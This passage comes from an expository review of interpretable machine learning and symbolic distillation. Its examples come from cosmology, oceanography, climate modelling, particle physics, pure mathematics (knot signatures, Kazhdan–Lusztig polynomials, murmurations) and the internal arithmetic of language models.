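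### Whether the inputs need to have meaning

One reply to Rudin is that her argument holds only where the inputs already mean something to people, as age and number of prior offences do, unlike single pixels. Rudin partly agrees, since her claim that readable models usually lose little accuracy is about structured data with meaningful features.

The results on tables suggest that meaningful inputs are not enough for interpretable models to match black boxes. The columns in TabArena come from real applications, but EBMs usually lost to boosted trees. Rudin would answer that such comparisons leave out the main benefit of a readable model, which is that analysts can spot faulty data and fix it. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and improving the data mattered more. TabArena can't test this because every model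 receives the same columns. Her claim is plausible, but analysts could also use a readable model to clean the data and then train a black box on the result.

For images, the reply is largely right. Prototype and bottleneck models give people meaningful parts to reason about, but they rely on an unreadable network to find those parts. An auditor can check how the model uses "grey wings" to predict a species, but not how the network identified the wings as grey.

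Weight-sparse transformers are a counterexample, because their circuits can be read from the input text to the output. They are too expensive to replace the largest language models, so the OpenAI researchers also trained sparse models together with *bridges*, which translate between a sparse model's internal values and those of an existing ordinary model. The sparse model then serves as an explanation of a black box that stays in use, and Rudin's objection applies wherever the two models disagree.

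## Distilled formulas in open scientific problems and how they extrapolate

An open scientific problem has no known answer to check a formula against, so many researchers give special weight to extrapolation, or predicting cases outside the range of the training data.

### The matter around dark matter halos

Dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. It gathers in clumps called halos, whose gravity pulls in the ordinary matter that forms stars. Cranmer and colleagues wanted to predict how much matter surrounds a halo from the halos near it. Their target was the overdensity,

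δ = (local density − average density) ÷ average density

so a halo with δ = 1 lies in a region twice as dense as average.

The data came from one simulation of the present-day universe, with 215,854 halos. Each halo had a mass, a position and a velocity. The researchers linked all halos within about 150 million light years of each other, which produced 30.4 million one-way links, and trained a graph network with an L1 penalty, the same design that had recovered force laws. Only one message component carried information, so symbolic regression had just two functions to find. Together they gave

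eᵢ = sum over neighbours j of (C₄ + Mⱼ) ÷ (C₅ + (C₆ × distance)^C₇)

δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ ÷ (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ)

Here Mᵢ is the mass of the halo, Mⱼ is the mass of a neighbour, and the Cs are fitted constants. Heavy, close neighbours contribute most to the sum. The researchers also distilled a formula from a network that received no masses, because astronomers can observe velocities more directly than masses. This formula uses the relative speed of two halos in place of the neighbour's mass, which makes sense because a heavier halo pulls its neighbours in faster.

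| Formula | Fitted constants | Average error in δ |
|---|---|---|
| Same value for every halo | 1 | 0.421 |
| Hand-made, using total mass within a fixed radius | 3 | 0.121 |
| Distilled, without masses | 7 | 0.120 |
| Distilled, with masses | 7 | 0.0882 |

To test extrapolation, Cranmer and colleagues removed the 20% of halos with δ above 1, trained a new network on the rest and distilled it again. This produced a formula of the same form, and they fitted its constants only to the remaining halos.

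| | Error on training halos | Error on held-out halos | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 | 124% |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 | 10% |

Replacing the network with the formula raised the error by 28% within the training range but lowered it by 37% outside that range. One likely reason is that networks of this type compute functions made of many flat pieces, and beyond the training data they continue the last piece in a straight line.

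The result is good evidence that the formula extrapolates better than this network, but weaker evidence for a new law of cosmology. Cranmer and colleagues give no held-out error for the hand-made formula, which might have extrapolated just as well. The overdensity is also an average of the matter near a halo, so it is not very surprising that a sum of nearby masses keeps working in denser regions.

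### Rogue waves

Oceanographers call a wave rogue if it is more than twice the significant wave height, a standard measure of how rough the sea is. In *Machine-Guided Discovery of a Real-World Rogue Wave Model*, Häfner, Gemmrich and Jochum (2023) distilled a formula for the probability of a rogue wave. They started with 1.4 billion waves recorded by 158 buoys off US coasts and condensed them into 12.9 million records of sea conditions. Each record also included the height of the largest of the next 100 waves.

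The researchers drew a diagram of the causes that earlier work had proposed and chose ten candidate variables from it. They then trained 24 networks on different selections of these variables and judged each network by how well it predicted rogue waves and how much its predictions changed when they retrained it on one kind of sea, such as summer seas or shallow water. The predictions should change much less if the network relies on real causes rather than coincidences.

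| Variables in the network | Prediction score (higher is better) | Change after retraining (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Crest-trough correlation only | 4.51 | 8.2 |
| The five chosen variables | 6.06 | 11.3 |
| Eight variables | 6.60 | 17.0 |

Häfner and colleagues chose the network with five variables as the best compromise, and PySR turned it into a formula:

P = exp[−12 + 3.8r − ½ ln s + 66ε² − √ε − 0.23ε ÷ (D × b)]

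The crest-trough correlation r measures how closely a crest's height matches the depth of the trough next to it. The spread of wave directions in radians is s, the wave steepness is ε, the water depth relative to the wavelength is D, and b describes the range of wave frequencies. For r = 0.88, s = 0.227 (13°), ε = 0.008, D = 0.6 and b = 0.14, the exponent is −8.02 and the probability is 0.00033, or one wave in about 3,000. The network gives the same probability for these conditions, which are among the most dangerous it found.

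The formula outperformed four existing theoretical models on buoys kept out of training, in every type of sea except one found in shallow water. The network outperformed the formula in every type, though Häfner and colleagues describe the margin as small.

Part of the distilled formula, −12 + 3.8r, is close to known theory. Here r is the crest-trough correlation. An older model by the oceanographer Aziz Tayfun has an exponent of −16 ÷ (1 + r), which is approximately −12 + 4r when r is near 1. Symbolic regression found this part without being given Tayfun's equation, but people had supplied r as a variable. Häfner, Gemmrich and Jochum (2021) had already reported in *Real-world rogue wave probabilities* that crest-trough correlation was the dominant variable and accounted for about a tenfold variation in risk.

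Häfner and colleagues also influenced the form of the equation by picking it by hand from the Pareto front. They required all five variables and at least two terms with steepness, which they expected to act in more than one way. They suspect that one of those terms, −√ε, may reflect a fault in the buoys' sensors. If so, the test on unseen buoys would not have exposed the fault, because those buoys belong to the same network and probably share it.

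### Cloud cover in climate models

Climate models typically divide the atmosphere into cells 50 to 100 km wide. Many clouds are smaller than this, so the models need a formula for the share of each cell that clouds cover. In *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023) looked for a better formula using simulations with 2.5 km cells, which are small enough to show storms directly. They averaged the results over 80 km cells and tried to predict cloud cover from 24 variables.

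The researchers picked these 24 variables and used neural networks to rank them, starting with none and repeatedly adding the variable that most improved a network's predictions. The first five added were relative humidity, cloud ice, cloud water, temperature and the change in humidity with height. The researchers gave these five to PySR, which fitted formulas directly to the simulation data rather than to a network's output. This is not symbolic distillation in the strict sense, because the networks were used only to select the variables and provide an accuracy target.

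From about 600 formulas, Grundner and colleagues chose one with 11 adjustable constants that was accurate, readable and consistent with most of their seven physical rules, such as that cloud cover must not fall when humidity rises. It adds three parts, which depend on humidity and temperature, on the change in humidity with height, and on cloud water w and cloud ice i in milligrams per kilogram of air. The third part is

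−1 ÷ (w/1.16 + i/0.31 + 1.06)

At average humidity and temperature, with no change in humidity with height and no ice, the first two parts add up to 0.44. With 10 mg of cloud water, the third part is −0.10, so clouds cover 34% of the cell. With 1 mg, the third part is −0.52 and the total is below zero, which the formula treats as a clear sky.

The formula had an R² of 0.940, compared with 0.962 for a network with the same five inputs. A network with only four inputs also did slightly better than the formula, at 0.944, so the search had not found the best way to combine the variables. A network with all 24 inputs had less than a third of the formula's squared error.

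Grundner and colleagues then tested their models on ERA5, a record of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. Its amounts of cloud ice and water differ from those in the simulations, and every model failed on it, with an R² below 0.15. The formula adapted better when little data was available. After the researchers adjusted each model using a single column of air at a single moment, the formula's squared error was 148, compared with about 200 for the best networks. With much more data for the adjustment, the networks again outperformed the formula.

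The formula's shape therefore carried over to the new data, but its constants did not. One of them fell by half, which made the term for the change in humidity with height eight times smaller. Such a change is acceptable in a rule of thumb for 80 km cells, but not in a law of nature.

*Discovering Boundary Equations for Wave Breaking using Machine Learning* (2024) applied symbolic regression directly to simulated ocean waves, without a network, and found an equation for how the water's surface moves, including when a wave breaks. A network is more useful when the data don't contain the quantity the formula should predict. For example, a buoy records whether a rogue wave arrived, but not how likely it was. Häfner and colleagues used a network to turn millions of these yes-or-no outcomes into smooth probabilities, which PySR could then fit.

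### A particle tagger and a robot arm

The network in the quark-gluon study by Vent and colleagues received far more inputs. Each jet had up to 100 particles, each described by seven measurements of direction, momentum and energy, as well as its type and charge. After training on 400,000 simulated jets, the network summarised each jet in 64 internal numbers. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random quark jet above a random gluon jet, was 0.902. A simple classifier matched this using five weighted sums of the 64 numbers, and with three sums its AUC was still above 0.89.

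The researchers compared these three sums with standard measurements of jets and about 1,000 systematically generated ones. The first sum mostly reflected the number and variety of particles, the second how far energy spreads from the centre of the jet, and the third how evenly the particles share it. Physicists had chosen the measurements, and the researchers used the network to identify which ones mattered. Vent and colleagues then used the leading ones as inputs for their formulas. The weighted sums also worked on jets from a second simulation program, but with lower scores. Real collisions would be a harder test, because both programs simplify the physics.

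For Seabourne and Cicirello's six-joint robot, the inputs were the angle, speed and acceleration of each joint (18 numbers in all), and the outputs were the torques at the joints. The training data covered 67 minutes of movement and the test data another six.

| Model | Average R² | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Network with separate parts for mass, potential energy and friction | 88.8% | 0.49 ms |
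| Formulas for mass and potential energy, network for friction | 88.4% | 0.16 ms |
| Formulas for all three | 81.5% | 0.10 ms |
| Ordinary network | 88.1% | 0.19 ms |

Almost all the loss came from friction. The friction formula had only two terms per joint, one for the direction of movement and one for the speed, but adding more complicated terms did not help.

Seabourne and Cicirello chose the candidate terms themselves. They used polynomials to keep the formulas fast to evaluate, although they knew that the true expressions for mass and potential energy consist mainly of sines and cosines of the joint angles. A polynomial can match a sine only over a limited range of angles, so these formulas can be accurate on ordinary movements without being the robot's actual equations.

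### Networks built to extrapolate

Georg Martius and Christoph Lampert introduced *equation-learner networks* in 2016 to make networks extrapolate better. Their units apply operations common in scientific formulas, such as sine and multiplication, instead of all applying the same simple curve. Training also pushes most of the weights to zero, so a person can read the remaining connections as a formula. An ordinary network trained on part of a sine wave typically continues it as a straight line, but an equation learner can continue it as a wave if training has selected the sine unit.

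Bahl, Fuchs and colleagues (2025), in *CP-Analyses with Symbolic Regression*, used a later network of this kind, called SymbolNet, to study the Higgs boson. They trained it in three stages:

1. The program adjusts the weights as in any network.
2. It also adjusts a threshold for each weight, and treats a weight smaller than its threshold as zero. A penalty encourages high thresholds.
3. It fixes the weights and adjusts only the thresholds, which removes more connections and operations. A removed sine passes its input on unchanged, and a removed multiplication becomes an addition.

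Removing a weight is all or nothing, so during training SymbolNet uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead.

An equation learner adjusts all its weights together, so it can handle more inputs than an evolutionary search such as PySR. But it still needs the right operations. Without division, for example, it can only approximate 1/r² over the range of its training data, and the approximation will fail beyond that range.

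A formula can also have properties that hold for every input and so need no extrapolation test. Bahl and colleagues looked for quantities that change sign under CP, a transformation that swaps particles with antiparticles and reflects space. One known example multiplies the sideways momenta of two jets by the sine of the angle between them. CP reverses the angle and therefore the sign of its sine, so the product changes sign for every possible collision. A reader can check this from the formula alone, but would have to test an ordinary network on one collision after another.

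### What success outside the training range shows

The argument for treating extrapolation as evidence for a short formula is that the formula has few constants to adjust. A network with thousands of weights can fit the same training data in many ways that give different predictions elsewhere. Once the data have fixed the constants in a three-constant formula, nothing is left to adjust, so if the formula is false, its predictions far from the data will probably be wrong. Similar reasoning suggests that a transformer that handles much longer inputs than it was trained on has learned a simple program.

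The strength of this evidence depends on how often false formulas would also pass. Suppose a formula has a 1% chance of being the true law, and the true law would certainly pass the test. Passing raises that chance to 17% if false formulas pass 5% of the time, but only to about 1.2% if they pass 80% of the time.

A pendulum shows how easy a test can be. The textbook formula for the time of one full swing is

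T₀ = 2π√(L/g)

where L is the pendulum's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. It gives 2.01 seconds for a pendulum one metre long, however far it swings. In reality, wider swings take longer. The table gives the true time as a multiple of T₀, along with the results of two other short formulas, in which θ is the largest angle the pendulum reaches, in radians.

| Largest angle | True time | 1 + θ²/16 | 1/√cos(θ/2) |
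|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1.002 | 1.002 | 1.002 |
| 20° | 1.008 | 1.008 | 1.008 |
| 90° | 1.180 | 1.154 | 1.189 |
| 150° | 1.762 | 1.428 | 1.966 |

Suppose researchers fitted the textbook formula for a pendulum's swing time, T₀, to swings of up to 10°, held out swings between 10° and 20° for testing, and could time each swing to within 1%. The formula would pass, because the true time is only 0.2% longer than T₀ at 10° and 0.8% longer at 20°. At 90°, however, it is 18% longer. Testing the formula on swings up to twice the largest fitted swing would not reveal this error.

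The other two formulas would also pass this test, and they would be hard to tell apart even with far more accurate timing. They disagree by 3% at 90° and by 38% at 150°, where both are clearly wrong.

In the rogue wave formula, the term −½ ln s grows without limit as the waves line up in one direction, which Häfner and colleagues consider a problem. Their buoys recorded almost no seas with s below about 0.2, so they suggest possibly replacing the term with (1 − s) ÷ (1 + s). For s between 20° and 90°, the two versions give risks within about 5% of each other. At s = 0.002, where the waves are almost perfectly aligned, the original gives a risk about eight times as high, and the buoy data can't show which version is more accurate.

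New conditions can make prediction easier. Grundner and colleagues trained their cloud models on 80 km cells and tested them on 40 km and 20 km cells. All the models did better on the smaller cells, including a simple older scheme with two constants. Large cells average away much of the information about clouds, and the inputs are more closely related to cloud cover in smaller cells. Success at 20 km therefore isn't evidence that a model has the right equation.

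Extrapolation is also weaker evidence if the held-out data helped to select the formula. If a search returns 20 false formulas and each independently has a 5% chance of passing the extrapolation test, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Formulas from one search usually resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. In the dark matter study, Cranmer and colleagues first found their formula using all the halos, including the densest, and a later search on the reduced data returned the same form. The low error on dense halos is still informative because the constants came only from the training halos, but the choice of form was not independent of the dense halos.

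A stronger test would fix the formula in advance and use conditions in which competing formulas predict different results. For the pendulum, one swing of 150° would rule out all three short formulas. For rogue waves, a wave-tank experiment with nearly aligned waves could distinguish between the two versions of the direction term.

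## Conjectures in pure mathematics found by inspecting networks

Tests on new data can make a formula for rogue waves more plausible but can't establish that it always holds. In pure mathematics, a proof can establish this, and a proved formula is true however badly it matches the network that suggested it. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, used networks to find relationships that mathematicians then proved. The networks indicated which quantities were related, and people worked out how they were related instead of extracting formulas from the networks.

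### From prediction to conjecture

The procedure has four steps:

1. A mathematician guesses that two properties of some kind of object are related, and computes both for many examples.
2. A network learns to predict one property from the other. If it beats chance on new examples, a relationship probably exists.
3. *Attribution* scores how much each input contributed to the predictions.
4. The mathematician proposes a formula, looks for counterexamples, and repeats the process with different inputs or examples.

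Davies and colleagues illustrate this with solids such as cubes and pyramids. Suppose a network has to predict a solid's number of faces from its numbers of corners and edges, its volume and its surface area. Attribution should give high scores to corners and edges and low scores to volume and surface area, which might lead someone to Euler's formula, faces = edges − corners + 2.

The attribution score of input i is

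rᵢ = average over all examples of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

Here L is the network's error on one example, and the derivative ∂L/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the error changes when input i changes slightly. Without the absolute value, an input that raises the error on half the examples and lowers it on the rest could score zero. The researchers rescaled the inputs first because the scores would otherwise depend on the inputs' units.

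If two inputs carry the same information, the network may rely on either, so a low score doesn't show that an input is irrelevant. A useful check is to train a second network on only the highest-scoring inputs and see whether it predicts as well as the first.

### The shape of a knot

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space. Two knots count as the same if you can bend one into the other without cutting it, and an *invariant* is a quantity that this bending doesn't change. The *signature* is an algebraic invariant, an even whole number calculated from a surface whose edge is the knot. A plain loop has signature 0, and the simplest real knot, the trefoil, has signature 2 or −2, depending on which mirror image it is.

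Other invariants come from geometry. The space around most knots has exactly one natural *hyperbolic* geometry, a curved geometry in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180°. Its volumes and lengths are therefore invariants. Davies and colleagues guessed that these geometric invariants might predict the signature, although no such connection was known.

A network with three layers of 300 units, trained on randomly sampled knots, gave the right signature for 78% of new knots, compared with 25% for chance, and was never wrong by more than 2. Three inputs stood out in the attribution scores, and a network trained on only these three did just as well.

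The three inputs describe a tube around the knot. If you cut the tube's surface open and lay it flat, you get a parallelogram. One side, of length λ, runs along the knot. The other goes once around the tube and ends a units along and b units across from where it began. The mathematicians combined these numbers into a new invariant, the *natural slope*:

slope = λa ÷ (a² + b²)

The slope is zero if the parallelogram is a rectangle, and large if it leans a long way. The signature turned out to be roughly half the slope. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, give the measurements for two knots:

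| Knot | λ | a | b | Slope | Half the slope | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6₁ | 3.93 | 0.72 | 1.02 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 12a52 | 27.72 | −1.28 | 0.51 | −18.61 | −9.30 | −8 |

Rounding half the slope to the nearest even number gives 0 for the first knot, which is correct, and −10 for the second, which is off by 2. A linear model that used only the slope matched the network's 78% accuracy, so the network had apparently learned nothing beyond the slope.

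### A false conjecture and a theorem

The first conjecture was that, for some constants c₁ and c₂, every hyperbolic knot satisfies

|2 × signature − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

where the volume is that of the space around the knot. Several large datasets supported this. The researchers then built about 36,000 knots by repeating patterns of twisted strands, specifically to break the conjecture, and found counterexamples.

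The 2024 paper explains why such knots cause trouble. When q full twists are added to three strands of a knot that run in the same direction, for large q the slope is about −9q and twice the signature is about −8q, each to within a fixed amount. The difference therefore grows roughly in proportion to q, while the volume stays below a fixed limit. With enough twists, the difference exceeds any bound of the conjectured form.

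Heavy twisting also creates a very short closed path in the space around the knot. The *injectivity radius* detects this. At any point, it is the radius of the largest ball that can grow around the point before it runs into itself, and the knot's injectivity radius is the smallest such value outside the tube. Including it gives the theorem that Davies and colleagues proved. For some constant c, every hyperbolic knot satisfies

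|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume ÷ (injectivity radius)³

The constant must be at least 0.23392, and the researchers think 0.3 may be enough. The injectivity radius rarely gets very small in practice, so the bound is usually useful. A second theorem avoids the injectivity radius by adding a correction for each short path that links the knot an odd number of times. The remaining error is at most a constant times the volume.

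The proof, which doesn't involve a network, divides the space around the knot into tetrahedra and uses them to build a surface whose edge follows the knot. The number of times this edge winds around the knot equals the slope, rounded to an even number. A 1978 theorem by Cameron Gordon and Richard Litherland then gives the signature as half this number plus a term that can be large only if the surface is complicated. The number of tetrahedra limits how complicated the surface can be.

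The million or more knots that fit the first conjecture were weak evidence for it, because typical knots don't have hundreds of twists in one place. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that what a network learns applies only to the kind of examples it was trained on. Deliberately searching for exceptions improved the conjecture more than testing another million random knots would have.

### Whether the knot result needed a network

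In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, Davis (2021) argued that the network's contribution had been overstated. He divided the knot project into 11 steps and credited machine learning with two of them: showing that the signature was predictable, and narrowing about 12 inputs to three. People chose the invariants, invented the slope, built the counterexamples and wrote the proof. Davis also thought conventional statistics would probably have worked, because the problem had few inputs, a simple relationship and almost three million examples. Networks are most useful for data with thousands of inputs, such as images.

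He is probably right about the knots. A linear fit to λ, a and b would not have produced the slope, but other methods can detect nonlinear relationships. The slope formula, λa ÷ (a² + b²), has only 11 nodes when written as a tree, well within PySR's default limit. A direct search with all the invariants as inputs might have been difficult, but one given only λ, a and b could well have found the formula.

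*KAN* (2024) supports this view. It applied Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection, to the same problem with 17 inputs. A network with about 200 parameters was 81.6% accurate, compared with 78% for the original network, which had roughly a thousand times as many. *KAN* concludes that many such discoveries may be possible on a laptop. But the researchers already knew that the signature was predictable and which inputs mattered, so the discovery was easier to repeat than to make the first time.

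Davis also objected to the phrase "guiding intuition". A network that is right 78% of the time, mostly because of three inputs, doesn't help anyone understand why the relationship holds. *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) uses "intuitive" more loosely, for tasks such as spotting patterns and guessing where counterexamples might be. The knot project fits that description, though a person guessed where the counterexamples might be.

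### Permutations and their graphs

Davis thought the network mattered much more in the second project of Davies and colleagues, on *Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials*. Mathematicians use these polynomials to study symmetry. Each one is defined for a pair of permutations, or orderings, of N objects.

The same pair also defines a graph called a *Bruhat interval*. Its nodes are the permutations that lie between the two in a standard ranking by disorder, and an arrow joins two nodes if swapping two objects turns one into the other. In the 1980s, George Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently conjectured that the graph's shape, without any labels, determines the polynomial. This is the *combinatorial invariance conjecture*. The conjecture is hard to study by eye because the graphs for nine objects can have 362,880 nodes.

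The researchers trained a graph network on 24,322 of these graphs to predict the polynomial's coefficients. According to Davis, its accuracy ranged from 63% to 98% depending on the coefficient. Accuracy rose to between 95.6% and 99% when the network used a smaller part of the graph that earlier mathematical work had suggested.

For attribution, they kept the 1% of nodes to which the error was most sensitive and counted how often each kind of swap appeared among the arrows between them. Swaps involving the first or last object were unusually common, even though the network had never received the labels showing which objects each arrow swaps. The mathematicians had not expected this, and it led them to split each graph into a *hypercube*, the equivalent of a cube in any number of dimensions, and a graph that belongs to permutations of one fewer object.

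They proved that every Bruhat interval has one such split for which a formula gives the polynomial. This didn't prove combinatorial invariance, because finding that split requires the erased labels. They therefore conjectured that the formula works for every possible split, and confirmed this on about three million intervals of permutations of up to seven objects and more than 130,000 of permutations of eight or nine.

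### What became of the conjecture

Progress over the next few years was partial. In *Flip Combinatorial Invariance and Weyl groups*, Esposito, Marietti and Stella (2025) proved that the lower coefficients of some closely related polynomials are invariant, and noted an earlier proof of the full conjecture for a special class of intervals. In January 2026, Barkley, Gaetz and Lam proved invariance for one coefficient of the original polynomials in *Combinatorial invariance for the coefficient of q in Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials*. *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* (2026) used the approach suggested by inspecting the network to prove a related conjecture for the standard type of hypercube split. A proof for all types would have implied combinatorial invariance for permutations.

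In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of combinatorial invariance, written by an internal model. It is one of more than a hundred groups of results listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). The proof doesn't by itself settle the hypercube conjecture of 2021, which makes the stronger claim that one particular formula works for every split.

Another stronger version is that the shape of a *flipclass* alone determines how many of its paths are "increasing" in a certain sense. A flipclass is a set of paths through the graph that you can turn into one another by changing one node at a time. This version is false for some groups of symmetries, including those of the icosahedron. In *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues*, Esposito, Marietti and Paolini (2026) proved it for flipclasses with exactly one increasing path, but they say it is still open for the groups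 that matter most here.

### Murmurations

The discovery of a pattern in number theory also began with successful predictions, but it did not come from attribution. An *elliptic curve* is an equation such as y² = x³ − x. Its *rank* measures how many solutions it has in fractions, and a curve of rank 0 has only finitely many. Ranks are hard to compute, but for any prime p it is easy to count the solutions modulo p, which are the pairs of whole numbers x and y from 0 to p − 1 for which both sides of the equation leave the same remainder when divided by p. The number a_p is p minus the number of these solutions. For y² = x³ − x and p = 5, there are 7 solutions, so a₅ = −2.

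Around 2020, Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver found that standard classifiers could predict a curve's rank very accurately from a list of these numbers. This was not surprising, because mathematicians had known since the 1960s that curves of higher rank tend to have more solutions on such clocks. In 2022, they and Alexey Pozdnyakov tried to find out what the classifiers might be using. They took thousands of curves of similar complexity, averaged a_p over those of the same rank, and plotted the average against p.

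The averages rose and fell in waves, with the rank 0 average high where the rank 1 average was low, and vice versa. The researchers named the waves *murmurations*, after the shifting shapes of starling flocks. An individual curve shows no such pattern, which may be why nobody had noticed it.

In 2023, Nina Zubrilina proved that similar waves occur in *modular forms* and gave an exact formula for them. Every elliptic curve corresponds to a modular form, but most modular forms don't come from elliptic curves, so the original pattern still lacked a proof. In 2025, Will Sawin and Andrew Sutherland proposed an explicit formula for elliptic curves, supported by a theorem about a smoothed version of the problem and data from a very large number of curves.

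Davis's question applies here too. Anyone with a table of elliptic curves could have plotted these averages decades earlier, and the classifiers' main contribution was to give people a reason to do so.

### Conjectures when AI can also prove theorems

In 2021, Davies and colleagues described a division of labour in which networks detected patterns and mathematicians proved theorems. AI systems now prove major conjectures directly. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed the next day that the proof is correct. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

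A conjecture drawn from a trained predictor is therefore less useful as a step towards solving a famous problem. Caselli and Marietti had largely finished the method in *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group* (2026), which computes Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials from unlabelled graphs, when OpenAI's proof of combinatorial invariance appeared. That conjecture had been their main motivation, but they argue that the method is of independent interest. It computes the polynomials for a family of graphs, which is useful regardless of how the conjecture is proved.

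Short statements may also be worth more when proofs are very long. A person can read the knot inequality, for example, in a minute and use it without reading its proof. The Lean community hopes mathematicians will now explain the new ideas in the Riemann proof. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published in October 2026, calls the company's manuscripts "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to study them.

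A prover also needs a statement to prove. Nobody had asked whether a knot's signature was close to half its slope, because nobody had defined the slope. Language models can now supply some of these statements. Esposito, Marietti and Paolini disclose that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 together suggested one of the paper's theorems and its proof. Trained predictors will likely remain most useful for relationships that appear only across thousands or millions of computed examples, as murmurations do. A language model could train such a predictor as easily as a mathematician could.

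## Learned structure that has no short formula

The network that predicted knot signatures learned little beyond one short formula. Networks trained on text, proteins or weather must fit far more varied data, and short formulas capture much less of what they learn.

### Formulas inside a language model

Tan and colleagues measured this loss when they replaced feed-forward blocks of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with formulas. The original model's perplexity was 10.79, roughly as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens at each step. The researchers ranked the 28 blocks by how much replacing each one alone harmed the model, and started with the least harmful replacements. In one control, they compressed the blocks' inputs and outputs but kept the blocks running. In the other, they removed the blocks.

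| Blocks affected | Speed gain with formulas | Perplexity increase: formulas | Perplexity increase: compression only | Perplexity increase: blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 7.4% | 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 12.6% | 3.42 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| 7 | 18.7% | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 |
| 10 | 28.8% | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 |

With up to three blocks, compression alone did about as much damage as compression and formulas together. Each block takes in 1,536 numbers and returns 1,536, so cutting these to 32 and 8, respectively, is severe. The compression method, principal component analysis, keeps the directions in which the data vary most and discards many small variations, some of which the model evidently needs. From four blocks on, compression alone did more damage than compression and formulas together, perhaps because the original blocks react badly to distorted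 inputs, while short formulas react more smoothly.

The formulas look worse in the last column. Removing one block raised perplexity by 0.57 and replacing it with formulas raised it by 0.44, so by this measure the formulas preserved only about a fifth of the block's contribution. When two to seven blocks were replaced, the share was between a quarter and a third. These were also the easiest blocks to replace. In the second block of the network, compression alone raised perplexity by 4.8 and compression with formulas raised it by 1,982, so the formulas caused nearly all of the increase.

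Tan and colleagues report that the models with one to seven replaced blocks lie on the Pareto front of speed and perplexity among models of similar size. Their measurements support this only up to four blocks. With five replaced, the model had a perplexity of 14.21 and processed 5,302 tokens per second. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a smaller model with no replaced blocks, had the same perplexity and processed 6,048 tokens per second. The comparison is rough because the two models divide text into tokens differently.

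### How language models add

A model's answers can follow a short formula even if the mechanism that produces them doesn't. The correct answer to an addition problem is a + b, but researchers have disagreed about how language models compute it. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides most of the earlier work into two groups, one finding that models use an algorithm and the other that they use a collection of rules of thumb.

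In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argued that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, which they called a "bag of heuristics". They studied four models, including Llama3-8B, using *activation patching*. They ran a model on one problem, replaced a single internal value with the value from another problem, and measured how much the answer changed. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce most correct answers. Many of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. For 226 − 68, one neuron raised the scores of all answers between 150 and 180. If another neuron favoured answers ending in 8, and a third favoured answers between 140 and 165, only the correct answer, 158, would fit all three patterns.

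The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to a rule of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the rule, and by less on other problems. But the matching was fairly lenient, because a neuron counted as following a rule if the overlap between its strongest responses and the rule's problems exceeded 60%. People had also chosen the rules by looking at the neurons' responses.

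Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found an algorithm in three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied. They described each number a by nine coordinates. One is a itself, and the others are

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each pair places the number on a circle with T positions. On the circle with ten positions, which represents the last digit, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. The angles add to 540°, which is the same direction as 180°, the position of numbers ending in 5. Small networks use this same clock method for modular addition. Here, several circles and a straight line determine the other digits.

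To test this description, the researchers used these nine coordinates to rebuild the language model GPT-J's internal values for one of the numbers, then patched the rebuilt values into the model. These had 86% of the original values' effect on the answer. But the researchers couldn't isolate the step that multiplies sines and cosines to add the angles, and they acknowledged that the clock might be one of several methods the model uses.

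The two accounts can both describe the same neuron. A neuron that responds to even answers follows a rule of thumb and also marks a position on a circle with two positions. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that fit both descriptions. The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the outputs of each group add up to a vector pointing to the answer's position on the circle for that period. Switching off all 28 reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the remaining neurons in the layer's feed-forward block reduced it only to 86%.

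The same neurons compute which month comes six months after August. Feucht and colleagues found that the model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 and converts 14 to February in later layers. It doesn't use a circle with 12 positions at this step, although it represents months that way elsewhere. When the model answered month questions wrongly, it had still computed the right sum in 63% of tests, so many of its errors came from the conversion.

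Finding circles in a model does not show that the model uses them. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same periods of 2, 5 and 10 in counts of how often each number occurs in text, with no model involved. A recurrent network trained on the same text had a stronger period of 10 than a transformer, but a linear readout of its number codes identified a number's last digit no better than chance. Feucht and colleagues' evidence is stronger because they changed the values on the circles and the model's answers changed as predicted, though they had to make the changes ten times larger than the natural values.

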